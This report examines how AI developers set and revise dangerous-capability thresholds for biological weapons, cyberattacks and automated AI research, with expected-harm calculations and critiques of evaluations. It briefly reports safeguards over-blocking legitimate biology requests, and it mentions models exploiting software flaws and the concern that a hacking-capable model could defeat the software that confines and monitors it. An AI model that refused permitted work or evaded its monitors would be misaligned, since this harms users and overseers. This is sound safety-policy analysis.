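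Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 under the new wording and judged that it fell short of the threshold, but added that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The February wording described almost the same kind of help. It is still uncertain whether Mythos 5 would have met the old threshold, because that version also required a weapon far worse than Covid-19, while the new one requires only a comparable weapon. The revision therefore made the threshold easier to meet on severity but harder to meet on help. "Clarification" understates this change, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could provide significant help.

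### Rule-out tests and the decision of May 2025

For the first two years of safety frameworks, developers mostly relied on rule-out tests, in which only a low score is informative. These tests stop being useful once models pass them, a problem researchers call *saturation*. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions include images and on which experts average 0.221. Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports scores of 0.55 for Claude Opus 5, 0.59 for Mythos 5 and 0.58 for Mythos 5.1. An older implementation reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5, scoring them 0.59 and 0.56, and differences of that size are not evidence of who could make a weapon.

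Anthropic prepared for saturation, perhaps unintentionally, when it revised its policy in October 2024. Instead of running tests specified in advance, the company now had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model might be dangerous.

In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for helping novices with biological weapons, though it did not conclude that the model had done so. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) covers biological tests including virology questions, longer planning tasks, probing by experts and trials of how much the model helped people. In one trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those with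 Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about two and a half times as much. Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its third set of safeguards, which it had not used before. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed the range of insiders whom ASL-3 security had to resist.

ASL-3 includes classifiers (smaller models that block dangerous exchanges), special access for trusted users, rewards for finding ways around the protections, and tighter security for the model's weights. The trigger therefore had real consequences, but the protections were less complete than they appeared. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not cover contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026, a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026.

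The safeguards also hindered legitimate users. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on that model by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons. Wrongly blocking a request is a different kind of false alarm from wrongly flagging a model, but acting early on a model exposes its users to such blocks.

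Other developers reached the same point within months. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It said this was a precaution and that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level, which it sets below the threshold, and added protections while it kept investigating. By 2026 several frontier developers had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*.

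### Novices in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, while companies were making these decisions, researchers ran an experiment close to the one Karnofsky had described as a feasible substitute for the impossible one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a physical laboratory with either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. The five tasks together modelled the practical work of producing a virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and assessors did not know which group each participant was in. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks. The researchers also recorded success at each task and progress through its intermediate steps.

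Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence, a difference that chance easily explains. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, but even that fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through tasks they did not finish.

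The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they did not help at all. If AI had doubled the completion rate, about ten people with AI would have finished, compared with five without it, and a trial of this size would probably not have confirmed the difference. The estimated range of effects includes both a slight hindrance and a more than twofold benefit.

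High scores on written tests are weak evidence of how much a model would help someone in practice. By the time of the trial, the best models already outscored expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, and Opus 4 had raised the scores of written plans 2.5-fold. Neither result carried over to lab work to nearly the same degree. A novice who asks good questions and gets good answers can still contaminate a sample, misjudge how healthy cells look, or fail to notice which step went wrong.

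Judging by this trial, the alarm of May 2025 probably came early, as Karnofsky's buffer was meant to ensure. The trial also shows why companies can't just wait for better evidence. It ended in August 2025, and by the time Hong and colleagues reported it the following February, developers had replaced the models it tested. Its finding doesn't extend to the models of late 2026, or to users who have had another year to learn how to work with AI models.

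### From threat model to judgment: Mythos 5.1

The known-weapons threshold no longer distinguishes between new Anthropic models, so attention has moved to novel weapons. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows every step from a threshold's wording to a decision.

The threat model is a team with money and trained scientists that lacks one of the few people in the world who know how to do the hardest parts. The threshold therefore requires that the AI model be able to stand in for that person throughout the project. Since nobody can test this directly, Anthropic splits the work into components and tests each, mostly on a version of the model trained without the usual refusals. For the automated tests, it sets in advance a score that it would consider "notable".

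| Automated test | What it measures | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Planning a complex process from start to finish | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answering specialist questions that include images | 0.221, the expert average | 0.58 |
| DNA screening | Designing DNA that the checks of synthesis companies would miss | Success on all 10 targets by at least one method | 1 of 10 |
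| RNA design | Analysing unfamiliar sequences and designing better ones | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people, then the best of them | Above the 75th percentile |

The first three tests concern known weapons. The RNA design test bears on novel ones, as does another test, on predicting whether altered viral shells will assemble. Anthropic calls the RNA test an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient", because a person can design sequences well and still be unable to do anything else the project needs. Anthropic also doubts its DNA screening test, because the automatic marking can pass designs that wouldn't work and fail some that would. It plans to drop that test.

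No combination of these scores counts as crossing the threshold, so people have to decide whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic asked specialists in biological and chemical defence to develop scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could supply). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. This spread suggests that the result depends heavily on which expert uses the model.

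In an exercise with a benign goal, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. If the threshold is whether a model can replace scarce expertise, the models appear to have done so in this exercise.

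Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold. Its experts found overly optimistic plans, quantities wrong by a factor of ten, and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model corrected itself readily when challenged, but people without the relevant knowledge tended not to challenge it and carried the errors forward. If only a specialist can catch the model's mistakes, a specialist is still needed. That argument is persuasive for a long project in which one bad step ruins the rest, but less so for a team of good scientists who check one another's work. Five plans for protecting a crop are not enough evidence to settle the question. In an outside review, MCNAIR points out how much the decision depends on exercises run by people.

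The autumn's later models followed the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons, because it did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the second threshold. In November Anthropic reached the same judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes that model's results from another set of planning exercises. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision and asks what kind of higher number would have changed it.

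Anthropic has not published what would trigger the threshold, so outsiders can read the scores and follow the reasoning but cannot predict the decision. The decision has a limited effect, however, because Opus 5.5 already has the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5, although Anthropic judges that neither has reached the threshold that would call for them. (Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and only approved organisations may use Mythos.) If a model reached the threshold, Anthropic would mainly have to prepare advice for policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon and report whether its protections met the stricter standard it recommends to the industry.

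### The missing cyber threshold

Cyber ability should be easier to turn into a trigger. Testers can let a model attack a realistic copy of a company's network without hurting anyone, whereas nobody can safely rehearse a biological attack from start to finish. OpenAI uses this advantage by basing its thresholds on tasks that a model either completes or doesn't, although someone still has to decide which targets are "reasonably hardened". In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first model to be treated this way, again as a precaution, without definitive evidence.

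Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) deferred setting a threshold for cyber operations, listing them among the abilities that needed more investigation. The concern was a model that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding chains of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic promised to consult experts and run tests, but it set no cut-off and did not tie any required safeguards to the results.

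Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has rows for known weapons, novel weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI and automated research, but the expected cyber threshold is missing from both that version and the July 2026 one. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to differ on cyber because they define the harm they are guarding against differently. Anthropic limits its policy to the most severe dangers, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's policy starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which a large cyberattack could plausibly reach. OpenAI also worries that a model able to break into systems could defeat the software that confines and monitors it, weakening OpenAI's protections against every other danger.

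That second reason is hard to rebut, and it applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI. Mowshowitz accepts that cyber risk alone may not be catastrophic enough, but he thinks it odd to leave it out of the main threat models. Anthropic's chief executive wants governments to require independent tests for four dangers, and he puts cyberattacks first.

Anthropic has still acted to limit cyber misuse. On 7 April 2026 it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports, the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. This ability closely matches both OpenAI's High threshold and the ability that Anthropic had promised to investigate. Anthropic also continues to test its models' cyber ability and apply safeguards to it. Opus 5.5 equals or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card, and Anthropic has temporarily given it a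 wider margin against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safeguards. These decisions may all have been sensible, but no published commitment required them, and Anthropic could reverse them without breaking any published cyber threshold.

### Testing intervals, safety margins and early warnings

A threshold protects people only if someone tests models before they cross it. Anthropic's first policy set a testing interval and a safety margin in terms of *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The company would test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and each round of tests was supposed to show that the dangerous ability was at least a sixfold increase away. If a model trained with effective compute C passed, the next tests would come at 4C and the ability should not appear before 6C, which left room for another 50%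 growth after those tests. The company would also test at least every three months to cover improvements made after the initial training.

Anthropic (2026) reports in its history of the policy that it finished one set of tests three days late and that the tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict ability that precisely. In October 2024 it responded by extending the testing interval from three months to six and replacing the fixed margin with informal estimates. The longer interval was reasonable because rushed testers may fail to draw out what a model can do, but removing the fixed margin left the testing schedule with no link to the danger. Anthropic now issues a general risk report every three to six months and analyses a model separately if it is "significantly more capable" than those already covered.

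An early-warning level is a simpler kind of margin. The developer picks a result below the threshold and commits to respond when a model reaches it. Google DeepMind's alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think worked this way, so the company added protections without first having to prove that the model was dangerous. Anthropic's notable scores, several of which Mythos 5.1 passed, resemble early warnings, but passing one does not trigger any particular response.

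An article on gentic.news about Mythos 5 argues that the lack of intermediate levels biases decisions towards "not crossed". When the only question is whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, any gap in the evidence counts against saying yes, and tests of rare expertise always leave gaps. At an intermediate level, the same gaps would count in favour of caution. For novel weapons, such a level might be reached when teams without a specialist match teams with one in a planning exercise. Mythos 5.1 came close to doing this, so had this level existed, Anthropic would have had to decide beforehand what its obligations to the public would be if the next model reached it.

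Early warnings of this kind work best when capability grows gradually. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that now limit these models, and doubts that current tests will reveal it in advance. The discovery might be a better way of using a model that Anthropic has already tested and released, in which case a testing schedule tied to new models would miss it.

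## Thresholds calculated from expected harm

Capability thresholds rarely specify how much added danger the public should accept, so even a careful rating of a model's helpfulness cannot show that it is too dangerous. An alternative is to decide how much harm is tolerable, estimate how much a given level of capability would cause, and set the threshold where the estimate reaches that limit.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue for this approach in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They define a *risk threshold* as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold describes only what the model can do, but the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access, and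 how well their targets can defend themselves.

In principle, Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds, because harm is what the public cares about. Measuring threats in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would show whether a company was tolerating far more danger from one threat than from another. Setting the limit in advance also prevents a company from seeing an estimate first and then deciding it is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, and ability is easier to test. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using the risk threshold to help choose a capability threshold. The company sets a tolerable risk, maps the routes from ability to harm, and finds the ability at which estimated harm exceeds the limit. It then relies mainly on the capability threshold when deciding whether to release a model.

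### What nuclear regulators tolerate

Nuclear regulators have used figures of this kind for decades. Koessler and colleagues report that in Britain, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A plant with an estimated risk of 1 in 50,000 could run, but its operator would have to keep looking for affordable improvements.

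Dutch nuclear rules also depend on the size of an accident. They allow a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, but only 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. A rule based purely on expected deaths would require the larger accident to be 100 times as unlikely, because it kills 100 times as many people. The Dutch rules require it to be 10,000 times as unlikely, so they treat one large disaster as worse than many small ones with the same total toll.

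Across industries and countries, the yearly chance that regulators tolerate of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. AI also has no obvious equivalent of a plant-year or aviation's flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm over 12 months, but note that this would miss a weapon that took several years to develop.

### The calculation

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to carry out the calculation. They want a common minimum threshold that outsiders can check, so that no company gains an advantage by choosing a looser one. They apply expected harm to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and use the rate of AI progress for automated research. For each type of attack, the formula is:

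Expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm that AI causes is the difference from the baseline, which is what would happen without it:

AI-caused harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

Anterola and colleagues add up this difference over all types of attack and multiply the total by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's online service. It is higher for a model that anyone can download, because users can copy it and remove its protections. It is lower for a model that only approved customers can use.

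One of Anterola and colleagues' ten cyber pathways covers ransomware attacks on large organisations and similar takeovers of whole networks. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The researchers assume that, without AI, there would be 50,000 attempts a year, half would succeed, and each success would cost $4 million. The baseline is therefore 50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million, or $100 billion a year.

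They then suppose that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview leads to 10 percent more attempts, and that 60 percent of these extra attempts succeed. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The 60 percent comes from a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts.

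| How the developer releases the model | Multiplier for this pathway | Added harm a year, this pathway | Added harm a year, all ten pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 2 | $24 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | 1 | $12 billion | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone can use it online, with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion |
| Only approved customers can use it | 0.009 | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
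| Only the developer's staff can use it | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Solving the same equation for P gives a cut-off. If society would tolerate $1 billion of added harm a year from this pathway, then 5,000 × P × $4 million must not exceed $1 billion, so P can be at most 5 percent. A model that succeeded more often than that would need safeguards or restricted access. If the model led to 10,000 extra attempts, the cut-off would fall to 2.5 percent.

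### Changing one input

Anterola and colleagues also give a much lower estimate of the success rate, 8.4 percent. They divide an attack into phases, such as getting in, spreading through the network and demanding payment, and multiply the chances of completing each. Replacing 60 percent with 8.4 percent, and changing nothing else, reduces the added harm from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion.

They acknowledge this sevenfold gap as an open question and use the higher figure in their totals. Neither figure comes from real attacks on large organisations. The simulated attack gives the model a fixed way into the network, which a real attacker would have to find. The chances for each phase come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), where they apply to ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms.

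The $12 billion estimate could also be too low, because it counts only the extra attempts and assumes that criminals already attacking large organisations would gain nothing from the model. If they used it too, and all 55,000 attempts succeeded 60 percent of the time, total harm would be $132 billion, $32 billion above the baseline. The estimate can therefore range from $1.7 billion to $32 billion with the same number of attempts and cost per success.

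### Which numbers are data

The ten baseline figures add up to $500 billion a year, the worldwide cost of cybercrime estimated by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) in *Global Cybercrime Damages*. They reviewed 27 earlier estimates, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, and then made their own from three sources. An American survey of individuals, scaled up to the world, gave about $200 billion in direct losses. A British government survey of businesses, scaled up the same way, gave another $200 billion, including the cost of dealing with attacks. Spending on security added about $100 billion. Their 90 percent confidence interval for the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

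Losses reported to the FBI are far lower. They were $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). CyberScoop points out that the FBI counts only the incidents people report to it, and many victims never do. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the FBI figure as a lower bound.

The $500 billion total and the results on the simulated network are evidence, though uncertain. Almost everything else is, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, their own judgment. They chose the number of attempts, success rates and costs for the ten pathways to make the baseline add up to $500 billion. They also chose the number of extra attempts that AI would cause, and they cite no source for the release multipliers. They leave out the help that AI gives defenders, although they calculate that if it offset three-quarters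 of the added harm from low-skill crime, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. They also use single figures, whereas *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), whose method they otherwise follow, recommends Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges to produce a spread of answers.

An outside figure suggests their split between pathways is badly off. Their two ransomware pathways together have a baseline of $155 billion a year, although one also includes other kinds of network takeover. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites an estimate that victims worldwide paid $813 million in ransoms in 2024. To reach $155 billion from ransomware alone, total harm would have to be about 190 times the ransoms paid, but in that paper's own example it is about five times.

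Anterola and colleagues are most confident that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. This conclusion holds at both ends of the baseline's confidence interval, and using the FBI's 2025 figure as the baseline would still give about $2.8 billion. But $1 billion is 0.2 percent of the $500 billion baseline, so almost any assumption that AI helps criminals leads to the same conclusion. In the same calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, nearly all of it from phishing and other low-skill crime, so a $1 billion limit would have ruled out public access to much weaker models too. Anterola and colleagues took the figure from state laws that apply it to a single incident, and they acknowledge that it doesn't match a yearly total.

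Nobody could confirm afterwards that a model had exceeded the limit, either. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data on cybercrime are too incomplete for anyone to directly detect gradual increases caused by AI.

### The cyber cut-off they propose

Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at all within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. They chose this point because no model before 2026 had done it, so they consider the first success a real change in ability. They did not derive the cut-off from this calculation, and they say it would stand even if the dollar figures were revised.

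This trigger is fairly good by the standards of the field. An independent body can run the test, and the fixed budget matters because models succeed more often when they can use more tokens. To prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues calculate a range of plausible success rates and require its lower end to be above zero. But this rule doesn't work, because with the statistical method they specify, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. For example, one success in 10 attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent.

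The chance of triggering the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 2 percent would have an 18 percent chance of triggering it in 10 attempts and an 87 percent chance in 100. Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix the number in advance but don't propose one.

In April 2026, GPT-5.5, with 2 successes in 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview, with 6, would both have met the cut-off. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply. But OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, although that model failed all 10 attempts. OpenAI's vaguer threshold, applied cautiously, led to safeguards two months before the proposed minimum would have.

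No existing body could penalise a company for ignoring the cut-off, which Anterola and colleagues describe as a minimum for setting and auditing companies' thresholds, not as a rule about release. The harm calculation still helps with choosing safeguards. To keep added harm below $1 billion, restrictions would have to cut criminals' use of the model to about 1.5 percent of what public access would allow. An auditor could test a company's identity checks and monitoring against that target, although the number depends on all the assumptions above.

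### Why there is no biological cut-off

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that they could not justify a threshold. Cybercrime is common enough that evidence from victims and investigators can correct a bad estimate. But sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that N is close to zero, nobody has observed P for a complete attack, and h is a hypothetical death toll. Experts could estimate all three, but there are too few past attacks to check their estimates against.

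The calculation would divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of completing each. AI gives the most help with planning, where the information tests are already saturated. The main remaining obstacles are physical materials and practical skill, and these stages also have the most room for improvement. A stage that already succeeds 80 percent of the time can improve by at most a quarter, while one that succeeds 1 percent of the time could improve a hundredfold. Some stages are easier than they look because they can be completed in more than one way. For example, two independent routes that each work 10 percent of the time give a 19 percent chance that at least one will work.

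No single test covers the whole process, still distinguishes between the best models, and has also been validated by several organisations. Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people come closest to covering the process, but outsiders cannot repeat them. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below Anthropic's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so these differences may be noise.

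Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future cut-off. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The trigger might be a 10 percent chance that the model at least doubles an attacker's probability of success. Anterola and colleagues would count only help with acquiring materials, preparing the weapon and delivering it, so that saturated tests of planning do not set off the trigger. That restriction fits poorly with the formula, in which doubling the chance of completing any stage, including planning, doubles the expected harm. The cut-off would miss the added harm from a model that really did double the chance of successful planning.

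### False precision

A figure such as $67.9 billion looks much more exact than it is. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form. Koessler and colleagues add that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the results they want "with an added veneer of plausibility". In the ransomware example, a company that wanted to release a model could use the 8.4 percent success rate, while a rival's critics could use the 60 percent rate from the same paper.

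Leaving numbers out of a threshold doesn't remove the assumptions behind it. Koessler and colleagues write that decisions about acceptable risk "are currently being made implicitly" whenever companies develop and release models. For example, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to added expected harm at a "severe scale". To apply it, someone has to estimate how many attacks the model would add, how many would succeed and how much they would cost. If that person writes down only "severe", outsiders can't tell whether they assumed 500 extra attacks or 50,000.

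Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, argue that thresholds should be quantitative so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. They propose representing uncertainty with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that can be updated as evidence arrives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies lower for leaving out numbers and gave an earlier Anthropic policy 25 percent for how well it quantified its thresholds.

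The reply is a good argument for publishing the assumptions, but not for using the total as a trigger. A limit does little to constrain a company that can change the estimate nearly twentyfold by choosing among defensible inputs. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps, which would make it harder for anyone to steer the total. The calculation is more useful for showing which unknowns affect the estimate most. In the ransomware example, whether existing criminals would also use the model changes the estimate by $20 billion, which is more than the whole original estimate. Researchers could investigate that question directly.

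Narrower calculations are easier to connect to a test. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* considers only programs that spread from computer to computer and destroy data. The main obstacle it identifies is developing exploits that work on widely used software without any action by the victim, and it estimates the damage if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers do so. That condition is close to a capability threshold, and testers could check for it without first agreeing on the total cost of cybercrime worldwide.

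## Thresholds for the automation of AI research

AI companies use their own models to help build better ones. If each generation speeds up work on the next, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than anyone can test for them or prepare safeguards. Researchers call a runaway version of this cycle *recursive self-improvement*. Anthropic cited this concern as a reason for adding a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024. It also thought a model able to speed up AI research might be an early sign of models that could automate research in other fields.

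The expected-harm calculation doesn't fit automated AI research, because the danger has no particular attack or victim. Anterola and colleagues point out that automated AI research could worsen other risks, such as people losing control of AI systems, and isn't tied to one route to harm. Companies have instead looked for evidence that a model can do a researcher's job, or that AI is improving faster than it used to.

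Outsiders have little access to either kind of evidence. The speed of a company's research depends on how its staff use AI, how much computing power they have, and what its unreleased models can do. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos.

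Even invited testers depend heavily on the company whose model they assess. In September, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the research ability of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member (METR, 2026). METR had access to the model for ten working days and ran only a few tests itself.

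### From a junior researcher to a doubling of progress

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help. In October 2024, the company downgraded this threshold to a "checkpoint" that triggered more testing, because it no longer thought early forms of that ability required stronger safeguards. A model reached the checkpoint if it could do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

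A model could meet the new research threshold by either fully automating the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works entirely remotely or dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, fitting two years of growth into one would mean a roughly 1,000-fold increase (35 × 35).

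| Version | Replacing researchers | Accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Fits two years of average 2018–2024 growth in effective compute into one |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | The same, as a separate level | The same, as a separate, higher level |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | Doubles the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
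| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same | Doubles both that expected rate and the fastest sustained rate ever observed without such help |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, described the acceleration as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic reports that readers found this ambiguous, since it could mean doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified that it meant progress. A footnote in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives the example of a year in which companies use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, so the gain would have to be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

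The pace criterion also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that a company cannot meet it just by buying more chips. Version 3.1 required that continuing the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.4 requires that it "seems likely to" do so.

The July revision made the threshold harder to meet. Suppose progress on some index would have slowed to 10 points a year without AI, AI raises it to 20, and the fastest sustained rate before AI began to help was 14. The new rate is double the expected one, so it satisfies that part of version 3.1, but not version 3.4, which would require 28.

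In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that it had this kind of case in mind. If AI's help merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may continue at a steady pace and never accelerate out of control. Anthropic adds that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". The explanation is reasonable, but in the example AI is already responsible for half of all progress. If the slowdown ended, the pace could jump, and this threshold would have given the company no warning.

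Dropping the junior researcher as the standard was a larger change. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The rewritten policy took effect two weeks later. A model that can replace one junior researcher would meet the old criterion but not the current one, which requires it to replace the whole research staff. Anthropic says in the current policy that adding earlier or easier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible, but it has not added any.

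Mowshowitz expects companies to change thresholds when crossing them looks harmless, but wants them to honour the original ones. The opposing view is that a company shouldn't be bound by a criterion it has come to think is wrong. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the February rewrite, acknowledges that some people will dislike the move away from "hard commitments", but points out that Anthropic was always free to revise its policy.

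### Asking the staff

Anthropic had tested the entry-level threshold with sets of research and programming tasks. By early 2026 its models had saturated most of them, so for Opus 4.6 the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the questions, which Anthropic shared privately. The most important one was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

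Five of the 16 participants initially chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that this counted a missing response as a no, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one didn't say.

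"Below 50 percent" was the lowest answer available, so the survey result would have been the same whether all 15 respondents thought the chance was 40 percent or zero. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent or letting people enter any number. It also thought the wording might have encouraged reassuring answers, since the introduction described the survey as a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

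Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct answers that were too high but not ones that were too low. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Employees may also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the result is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own productivity.

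METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. On the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. The conclusion was probably correct, but the survey was too weak to support it.

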